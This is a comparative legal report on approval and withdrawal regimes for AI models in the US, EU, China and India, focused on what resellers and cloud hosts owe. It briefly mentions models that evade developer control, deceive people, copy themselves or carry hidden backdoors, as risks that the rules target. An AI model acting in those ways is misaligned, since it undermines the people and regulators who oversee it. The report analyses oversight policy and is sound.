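Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, another Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were debating a "duty of care" for developers. The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps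 to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

A duty of care makes sense for a developer, which can test and retrain a model, but is much harder to apply to a reseller that can do neither. The power to block models matters more for sellers. Their exposure would depend on whether the senators borrow the FRONTIER Act's clause on outsiders, write a broader one or include none.

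Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported. Commerce could do so only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. No other federal body could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that arrangement because it lost its two newest models for 18 days as a result of one official's letter. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

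According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft covers only developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. However, if the judge's order counts as an injunction, Rule 65 would also bind sellers who knew of it and actively helped the developer to disobey, even if the bill never mentioned them. The cloud distributor would then be in much the same position as under the FRONTIER Act. It could be held in contempt of court, and a judge would decide how much it paid.

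### State laws, and what Congress would leave to the states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires developers to get state approval before release. Because the duties fall on developers, a cloud company that sells another firm's model violates neither law, even if the developer has not published a safety framework.

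Illinois also has a frontier safety law. Trahan's office expects the FRONTIER Act to replace all three laws with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The auditing category includes any catastrophic-risk rule that requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so a state could not set up its own premarket authorisation for frontier models. It could still regulate firms that deploy AI, as long as it put no obligations on developers about how they train or release models.

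A state legislature might use that exception to punish sellers directly, for example by fining any company that offered residents a model without a state safety certificate. A developer would then need the certificate to reach customers through the cloud, so it could argue that the state was in effect regulating release. Cloud companies might object too, but the bill protects developers from such state laws and does not protect a company that is "solely a deployer" of the model. A small reseller fits that description. Google trains its own models and also sells Anthropic's, so its status would depend on whether a court looked at the company as a whole or at the particular model. The phrase "the artificial intelligence model" favours the second reading, which would make Google solely a deployer of Claude and open to state penalties.

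This part of the bill may not survive. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and keep state laws that offer the public stronger protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November.

### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the AI Kill Switch Act is before the Homeland Security Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on his bill in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December. Lieu, elected House Democratic caucus chair in November, wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on January 3. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that the Senate group's bill might appear within a week.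 But senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

Any bill that has not passed by January 3 lapses and would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, which Democrats will control after winning both chambers in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for frontier safety rules but calls the scope and timing uncertain under a divided government. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), President Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the industry.

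In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and a likely candidate to chair it, published a framework that would move federal law closer to premarket authorisation. Independent auditors would verify that developers meet federal safeguards before releasing covered models. The election could improve the proposal's prospects, but it is still an outline without penalties, and it also focuses on developers.

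| Measure and status in December 2026 | Who has the duty | Trigger | Mental element | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (House committee; under revision) | Developer, affiliates, successors and assigns; outsiders acting in concert with them | Breach of a suspension order | Actual notice for outsiders; wilfulness for crimes | $10 million per violation per day; for crimes, a $1 million fine and ten years in prison |
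| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, ban on deployment (lapsed) | Developer, including a firm that fine-tunes the model | Deployment after a prohibition | Knowledge for prison; none stated for fines | $1 million per day; ten years in prison |
| Same bill, customer checks (lapsed) | Providers of cloud computing; sellers of advanced chips | Failure to follow identification standards for foreign customers | None stated | $1 million per day |
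| AI Risk Evaluation Act (not passed) | Developer | Deployment without taking part in federal testing | None stated | At least $1 million per day, with no stated cap |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House committee) | Large operators, perhaps including cloud distributors | Breach of shutdown rules or an emergency order | Unclear | $20 million per day |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft (not advanced before the election) | Developer | Breach of the duty of care or of a blocking order | Unclear | Unclear |
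| Anthropic's draft (private draft) | Largest developers; active helpers if Rule 65 applies | Breach of a court's suspension order | Actual notice for helpers | Probably contempt of court |
| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers | Failure to publish or report as required | None for most breaches | California: $1 million per violation; New York: $3 million for a repeat violation |

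## What does EU law ask of those who pass a model on?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission tell a developer to take a general-purpose AI model off the European market, a power that most of the US bills would create in the United States. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release such a model, so it becomes unapproved in the EU only when the Commission acts against it.

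The Act regulates models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose model such as Alder can perform many tasks, whereas a system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Firms that sell certain risky systems have their own duties, but firms that only sell access to a model have almost none, even if its developer has broken the rules.

### Release first, intervention later

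A model's provider is usually its developer, but another firm can become the provider. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to firms that build systems on the model. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the law presumes that the model carries "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

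According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the heavier duties apply, but the provider can still sell the model.

Article 93 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 93*) lets the Commission "request" that providers restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers what customers already have. The Commission may talk to the provider first. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

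The Commission can demand safeguards under Article 93 only if an evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, so as written it could let the Commission withdraw a model because its provider never wrote a copyright policy, although a court would probably find that disproportionate.

A provider cannot safely refuse a "request". Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first let the provider respond to its findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer would have a better defence under Article 101 than under the FRONTIER Act, whose civil penalty requires no proof of fault. Article 101 applies only to providers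 of general-purpose models.

### What a seller of a high-risk system must check

An AI system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose that the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes such a system available in the EU.

Before supplying the system, a distributor must check that it has a CE marking, a copy of the EU declaration of conformity and instructions for use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 24*. The distributor must also check that the provider and importer have met certain duties. Because the CE marking is the provider's statement that its product meets EU rules, the distributor does not have to test the system again.

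After these checks, a distributor must still hold back a system if information in its possession gives it reason to think the system breaks the rules. If it has already sold the system, it must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure that the provider or another responsible firm does so. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the distributor must immediately inform the provider or importer and the authorities. It must also show the authorities its records on request. EU law puts broadly similar duties on distributors of medical devices.

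Importers and deployers of high-risk systems have separate duties under Articles 23 and 26. An importer is an EU firm that brings in a system carrying a foreign firm's name. A penalty chart by the law firm Steptoe groups importers, distributors and deployers with providers of these systems under Article 99(4). The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover, so a distributor of a hiring program could face the same maximum as the developer of a frontier model.

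Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor also takes on the provider's full duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a reseller that marketed a general chatbot for screening job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system. A 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving access for tests. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

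Article 25 also affects firms that supply models to makers of high-risk systems. The two sides must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. The duty applies to any third party that "supplies" a model, which could include a cloud distributor as well as the developer. But the agreement is meant to make the finished product comply, and the cloud distributor does not have to check whether the developer has met its own duties.

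### A reseller with a non-compliant model

If Alder's developer never publishes the required summary of its training data, the Commission can fine the developer under Article 101. The Commission cannot use that article against the cloud distributor, the reseller or the independent host, because none of them is Alder's provider.

A firm that sells bare access to a model is neither a distributor nor any other kind of "operator" under the Act. The Act defines a distributor as a firm that makes an AI *system* available, and its clause on scope, reproduced by ETO Agora, likewise covers "importers and distributors of AI systems". Steptoe notes that national governments can add their own penalties and other enforcement measures, but they would struggle to use them against a reseller that has no duties under the Act.

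Treating a hosted model as a system would change little, because Article 24 covers only high-risk systems and general access to Alder has no high-risk purpose. One could argue that a hosted model is a system, since it runs on a machine, takes in text and infers what to send back. The argument is plausible for a cloud service that adds filters and other software to the weights.

A reseller that puts Alder behind a chat window is offering a system, and probably becomes its provider if it uses its own name. It must then make sure that users know they are talking to a machine. The fine for breaking this rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The reseller could be fined for failing to label its chatbot, but could not be fined under Article 101 for running it on a model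 that the Commission had told the developer to withdraw.

One reason to focus on developers is that the Commission can supervise a limited number of them more easily than thousands of resellers. Another is that a seller might be unable to tell whether a model complies. The developer owes technical information only to firms that build systems on the model, so a pure reseller has no right to it. A seller can easily notice a missing training summary, but the summary may not be due yet, because developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that went on the market before August 2025. These are good reasons not to make sellers judge compliance themselves, but they are much weaker once the Commission has demanded a withdrawal, because a seller then needs to know only that the decision exists.

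Firms that build systems on a model can report suspected breaches by its provider through a special Commission channel, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The general complaints tool excludes these breaches, so a reseller that has built no system of its own seems to have no formal way to report them.

The Act's bans may affect some sellers too. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover. The bans cover those who deploy a system as well as those who first put it on the market. A firm that turned an open-weights image model into such a service could therefore be fined for what the service did, even if the firm had trained nothing and the model's developer had complied with the Act.

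### When does cloud access place a model on the market?

Placing a model on the EU market is part of what makes a firm its provider. The Act defines this as first making the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether free or for payment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

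According to the guidelines, a model can be placed on the market through an API, a cloud service, a public download, a copy on a customer's own machines, or a chatbot or mobile app that contains the model. Only the first time the model becomes available in the EU counts as placing it on the market. If Alder's American developer first offers the model to European customers through a cloud company, the cloud launch places Alder on the market, and the developer is still the provider. If a second cloud company adds Alder a month later, it makes the model available but does not place it on the market again.

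The same reasoning protects download hubs. If a developer uploads its model to another firm's repository, the Commission treats the developer as the provider. But a cloud company that pays another firm to develop a model and then markets it as its own is the provider.

The guidelines do not cover a reseller that only renames Alder. Rebranding alone can turn a distributor of a high-risk system into its provider. But under the Act's definition, the provider of a model must have developed it or had it developed, and must also have placed it on the market under its own name. A reseller that rebrands a finished model appears not to meet the first condition.

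### The one-third rule for altered models

According to the European Commission, a host can also become a provider by changing a model in a way that significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

If Alder took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a host would have to use more than 10²⁵ on its own version to pass the threshold. At Williams and colleagues' figure of under 1% of the original training compute, typical fine-tuning would take less than 3 × 10²³, under a thirtieth of that threshold. If the developer has kept its figure secret and the host cannot estimate it, the test instead uses a third of a legal threshold. That legal threshold is 10²⁵ for a systemic-risk model, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other models it is 10²³, the amount of computing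 at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

The Commission admits that few modifications may reach the one-third threshold today. It chose the figure partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will alter the risks. But computing is a poor measure of danger here, because removing a model's safety training takes little computing. A host could offer an unsafe version of Alder without coming near the threshold. The Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards significantly changed the systemic risk, since it calls the one-third figure only "indicative". A host that relied on the figure would have little warning of that argument.

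It can be unclear who modified a model. A customer may choose the training examples and send them through an API, while the developer or cloud company holds the weights and does the fine-tuning. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. A cloud company that fine-tunes models for customers might therefore count as the modifier if a job were ever large enough.

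A modifier that does become the provider of an ordinary model must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the heavier safety duties. The EU rule exempts many dangerous changes, whereas the lapsed Romney bill in the US would have covered even harmless fine-tuning.

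### What if the developer stays out of Europe?

Suppose Alder's developer sells only in the US to avoid European paperwork, but a Polish firm obtains Alder there, builds a customer-service assistant on it and sells the assistant in the EU. The European Commission treats Alder as placed on the EU market when the assistant goes on sale. The developer is the provider, even though it never sold anything in Europe.

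But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the Polish firm becomes Alder's provider. The exclusion has to cover distribution and use, including use inside products meant for Europe. A developer that only turned European customers away from its own API might not have done enough.

The Polish firm would then need a summary of training data it had never seen and documentation of a training process it had no part in. If Alder also posed systemic risk, the firm would have to evaluate and secure a model it might access only through someone else's API. In practice, the rule comes close to banning companies from building European products with models whose developers have excluded Europe.

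But the guidelines apply this rule to a firm that integrates the model into a system, and don't mention one that only passes on access. If the Polish firm opened a US account and resold API access to European programmers, the Commission could argue that the firm had placed Alder on the market and should count as its provider for the same reason. The firm would answer that the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and that it had done neither.

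The Commission's reading is open to the same objection when a firm integrates Alder. It is a sensible way to keep a provider responsible for every model in use in Europe, but it stretches the wording of the Act. If the Court of Justice rejected it, Alder could be sold in the EU with no provider for the Commission to fine.

Small open-weights models raise a similar difficulty. A developer outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market. The Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence if the developer does not charge for them and publishes the required information, and if the models carry no systemic risk. The Commission may then have nobody in Europe to contact except the hosts, which have no duty to respond.

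### One withdrawal, several clouds

If the Commission requires the withdrawal of a model that runs on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud, the developer has to arrange it. Article 93 addresses providers and does not mention cloud companies. It also does not require the Commission to tell cloud companies about its decision or give them a deadline. The developer would use its contracts to ask each company to stop offering the model, much as Anthropic asked AWS to shut off Fable 5 in June 2026.

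The cloud companies would have to switch off the copies in European data centres and also block European customers from using copies elsewhere, because a customer in Paris can send requests to a server in Virginia. The developer may not have the billing addresses it would need to block those customers itself.

If one cloud company refused, the developer could say that it had done everything its contract allowed and so had not acted negligently or on purpose. The cloud company would owe nothing under Article 101. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, but unlike Article 101, it could punish a cloud company that agreed with the developer to ignore an order.

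The big cloud companies are unlikely to refuse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). They also sell their own models in Europe and need a working relationship with the Commission. But their commitments under the code concern their own models, and a small host with no models of its own has less to lose by refusing. If Alder's weights are public, the Act does not require independent hosts to remove their copies.

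### Dates and enforcement so far

The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the duties of those who sell high-risk systems, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to fine those providers and require withdrawals; transparency rules for chatbots and generated content |
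| December 2, 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, including distributors' duties |
| August 2, 2028 | The same rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The distributor's duties in Article 24 will therefore remain untested for at least another year. For models, the Commission's AI Office has sent its first formal requests for information, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Mondaq article describes two groups of recipients. One group was developers, reportedly including makers of the most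 advanced models, who had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other was more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks on compliance.

Both groups consisted of model providers. Any firm reselling the models of those 30 companies could lawfully continue, even where a summary was overdue.

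On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. Regnier also called the AI Act "fully enforced", which was true of the rules for model providers but not of those for high-risk systems.

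Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. If he is right, it could soon matter in practice who switches off a model offered on several clouds. Withdrawing an American developer's model would also cause the EU political trouble. Soares reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the bloc announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

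The Commission can also put pressure on large platforms through the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over the Grok chatbot, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform, Help Net Security reported. The investigation concerns X's responsibilities as a platform, so it does not depend on X being the provider of Grok's model. But X belongs to the same group as Grok's developer, so the case is a poor guide to how the Commission would treat an independent seller. The law's strictest duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and most API resellers and model hosts would be too small for these duties to apply.

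## How do China and India bind platforms and deployers?

In China, whoever offers a generative AI service to the public must get official clearance, even if another firm trained the model. The rule comes from the Interim Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other bodies in July 2023. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed a full national filing and 955 more had completed a lighter local registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

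### Anyone who serves the public is a provider

AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a translation of the Measures, defines a "provider" as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide a service, including through an API. This definition is much wider than the EU's. A cloud distributor, reseller or independent host that offered Alder to the Chinese public would be a provider, as would a deployer with a chatbot built on it. A download hub is harder to classify because it does not run the model.

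The Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, so a company can use an unfiled model for its own research or office work. Under Article 17, a public service has to file only if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase that the Measures do not define. The April 2023 draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before serving the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final article is narrower and leaves the timing to other rules.

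China's older rules on "deep synthesis", which covers generated text, voices and images, also apply to both the firms that offer such services and the firms that supply the technology. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by the law firm Han Kun, explains that both must file their algorithms if they could influence or mobilise the public.

Regulators must punish violations of the Measures under existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those do not cover the violation, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The Measures set no fine of their own and do not require proof that a seller knew the filing was missing. A reseller that did not know about the rule could therefore receive a correction order, but would probably have a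 chance to comply before losing its service.

Under Article 20, the CAC can ask other authorities to take "technical measures" against a service from abroad that breaks Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking it.

### What a service has to pass

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out the security assessment. A provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. The provider then submits a report signed by at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative.

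Most of the tests concern content. The provider checks its training data and the model's answers against a list of 31 risks, which range from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to discrimination, copyright infringement and unreliable medical information. It must write at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on a random sample of at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

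The training data must meet stricter thresholds, with 96% of items clean in a manual check of at least 4,000 and 98% clean in a larger automated check.

The committee also told providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The assessment therefore has little in common with the catastrophic-risk reviews in the US bills, although it similarly works as a condition of sale.

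*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard with the same main pass marks, took effect on November 1, 2025. It adds checks for hidden backdoors and rules for models that run on a user's own device, and it extends the test questions to every language and type of content that a service supports. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the English translation, thought it unclear how far officials could enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies were competing hard and updating their models quickly.

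Filing is formally different from getting a licence, but it involves more than submitting a form. In Beijing it took two months on average by early 2026, after the city introduced one-to-one guidance to speed it up, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Officials also have discretion, because a provider's report can conclude that its service only partly meets the 2024 requirements, and the committee did not specify whether such a service should fail.

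### Must a deployer use a filed model?

A firm that directly calls a filed model through an API registers its app with the local cyberspace office instead of repeating all this. Once the app is live, the firm must show the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. App stores and customers can check that number against a public list, but nobody could check the confidential letter that Commerce sent to Anthropic this way.

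The lighter route is available only if the underlying model has a filing. If Alder had no filing, a firm that put a chat window on it would have to file the service itself. A firm that fine-tuned a filed model and ran its own version might also have to file, since it would no longer be calling the filed model directly.

It is less certain whether a firm could get a full filing for a service built on somebody else's unfiled model. TC260's 2024 document rules this out: a provider that relies on a third party's foundation model "shall use a foundation model that has been filed". The 2025 standard has no such clause and does not settle whether the 2024 requirement still applies. Regulators could also rely on Article 7 of the Measures, which requires foundation models to have "lawful sources", but that phrase could just as well refer to licensing or theft. So a deployer that wants the quick registration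 must choose a filed model. The ban may have lapsed for a deployer willing to go through a full filing, but few firms would want to spend months on a filing to test this.

### The apps that disappeared in 2023

On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services in China. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) does not name the store, but press reports at the time identified it as Apple's. Many such apps were effectively resellers that charged for a chat window and sent users' questions to OpenAI's model.

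Apple told the apps' makers that deep-synthesis technology needed permits to operate in China and that their apps had none. One permit it named, from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is separate from the CAC's filing. Apple advised the makers to consult a professional about the deep-synthesis rules. The new filing system had not started, so Apple was enforcing older requirements.

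Apple acted as a gatekeeper in these removals. Chinese officials did not have to find and punish a hundred small firms one by one, because Apple could take all their apps off Chinese iPhones on the same day. Apple also had much more to lose in China than any of the app makers. But it used a broad criterion, removing apps that had a connection with ChatGPT and no permit, so it may have removed some whose makers could have fixed the problem if given time.

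### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC runs periodic enforcement drives called Qinglang ("clear and bright"). One in 2025 targeted AI misuse, including services that had not filed, and by June the CAC claimed to have acted against more than 3,500 AI products.

The CAC announced a larger campaign on April 30, 2026. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* reported that it would last four months and that failure to file or register was the first of seven targets in its opening phase. The CAC said that all generative AI services had to complete the required procedures. Another target was poor safety management of open-source models, which suggests that the regulator may not ignore download sites and hosts of open weights.

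Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that during the first phase of the campaign, regulators acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products and more than 26,000 accounts. They also took down over 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) says authorities "removed" the 14,000 products, but the Chinese verb, *chuzhi*, means only that they dealt with them, which could include a warning or an order to make changes.

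Those totals don't show how much of the enforcement involved unapproved models, because the CAC did not separate missing filings from the campaign's other targets, such as unlabelled AI images and weak content filters. It named no offending company and reported no fines. Local offices described their methods in general terms. Beijing's office took down a batch of apps and accounts, and Guangdong's office combined technical patrols with site visits and formal warnings to managers.

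Huawei may have made the most important change for sellers by adding a special check of AI filings and content labels to its app store. A local regulator might never notice the developer of an unregistered app, but the developer has to go through the store's review to be listed.

### Did enforcement bring in more filings?

Filings rose sharply after the campaign began. In 2025, 446 services filed and 330 registered, an average of about 74 and 55 every two months, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The figures for early 2026 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its entry on the following period, and those for the summer from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

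| Period in 2026 | New filings | New registrations | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 48 | 46 | Not begun |
| March–April | 72 | 49 | Announced on April 30 |
| May–June | 120 | 68 | First phase |
| July–August | 124 | 133 | First-phase results published on July 6 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 | Planned four months over |

The campaign probably did not cause most of the first jump in filings. If filing took about two months elsewhere, as it did in Beijing, many services that finished in May and June had applied before the CAC announced the campaign. Officials might have warned companies privately or sped up pending applications, but there is no direct evidence of either.

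Registrations fit the enforcement explanation better. They barely changed until May, then almost doubled from May–June to July–August, after Huawei had added its check, and reached about four times the 2025 average in September and October. Registration is also what the maker of an ordinary app needs, so registrations should rise most when an app store starts asking for a number.

But other causes are plausible. Beijing had made filing faster, and companies were launching more AI products anyway. Some local governments also paid firms to use filed models. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* offered to cover half of a firm's spending on a model service, up to 5 million yuan, if the service had a CAC filing and the firm did not resell it. A developer might file to win those customers even if nobody punished unfiled services.

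The CAC could help show whether enforcement led to wider compliance by publishing how many of the 14,000 products lacked a filing and how many of their makers later filed. It could also compare apps in Huawei's store with similar web-only products, which no store reviewer would check. Without such figures, the rise shows only that enforcement and wider compliance can occur together.

The new filings and registrations also provide little evidence about the foreign companies whose models the removed apps were selling. When Apple removed the ChatGPT apps, OpenAI lost some sales through intermediaries in mainland China, where it had already chosen not to offer its services. In July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from there. OpenAI had other reasons to stay out, including US–China tensions and the political content rules that a filed model has to follow. Its absence doesn't prove that pressure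 on sellers fails, since the pressure threatened little that OpenAI wanted. A better test would be a foreign developer that was actively seeking Chinese customers and had to choose between filing and losing its distributors. Meanwhile, some demand for foreign models went to a grey market.

### India's two weeks of permission

India tried a permission rule in March 2024 and dropped it within two weeks. In an advisory on March 1, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms and other intermediaries to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Intermediaries under Indian law include web hosts, search engines and online marketplaces. They also had to label the models' output as possibly wrong and report back to the ministry within 15 days. The ministry acted soon after Google's Gemini chatbot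 gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then junior technology minister, called a breach of Indian law.

The advisory had doubtful legal force. The ministry based it on the due-diligence duties in India's 2021 IT rules, but neither those rules nor the Information Technology Act behind them set up a permit for AI models. A platform that ignored the advisory would not have broken a licensing law, but it might have lost its protection from liability for what its users post. Indian law gives that protection to intermediaries that meet their due-diligence duties, and a court might have treated ignoring the advisory as a failure to meet them. Chandrasekhar presented permission as a kind of insurance for platforms against lawsuits from users.

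Technology firms and investors objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Every language model makes mistakes, and the ministry had not explained which models were unreliable enough to need permission. It had also set no application procedure or deadline for its decisions. A careful cloud company would have had to guess which models needed permission or withdraw its whole catalogue. On March 4 Chandrasekhar wrote that the rule was meant for large platforms and not for startups, but the advisory itself made no such distinction.

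On March 15, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report but kept the labels. Platforms also had to tell users, for example through a pop-up, that the output might be unreliable. A cloud company could then offer an untested Alder in India without asking the government, as long as it warned its customers.

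## How do other approval regimes treat sellers?

India's ministry told platforms to get permission for AI models but never settled what a seller had to check or what penalty it would face for a mistake. Older approval regimes for medicines, vaping products, pesticides and medical devices have detailed rules on both. All four can punish a firm for selling an unapproved product it did not make. They differ on whether the seller's ignorance matters and whether a supplier's written assurance protects the seller.

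### Medicines and the signed guaranty

In the US, Title 21 of the U.S. Code forbids the "introduction or delivery for introduction into interstate commerce" of a new drug without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The ban applies to anyone who does this, so a wholesaler that ships an unapproved drug to another state breaks the law just as the manufacturer would. Causing someone else to ship it is also an offence.

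Prosecutors do not have to show that the seller knew the approval was missing. For a first offence, the penalty provisions of the U.S. Code allow up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, although general federal sentencing law now permits larger fines. The maximum rises to three years and $10,000 for a repeat offence or for one meant to defraud or mislead. Congress required knowledge for some more serious crimes, such as selling counterfeit drugs, which carries up to ten years in prison.

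The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) concerned a firm much like a reseller that puts its own brand on someone else's model. Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged the firm and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, over adulterated or misbranded drugs, meaning drugs whose contents or labels broke federal standards. The charges did not involve a missing approval, but the same penalty clause covers that offence too. The jury could not agree about the company and convicted only Dotterweich. He got a $500 fine on each of three counts, with payment suspended on two, and 60 days' probation, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Case Law Database*.

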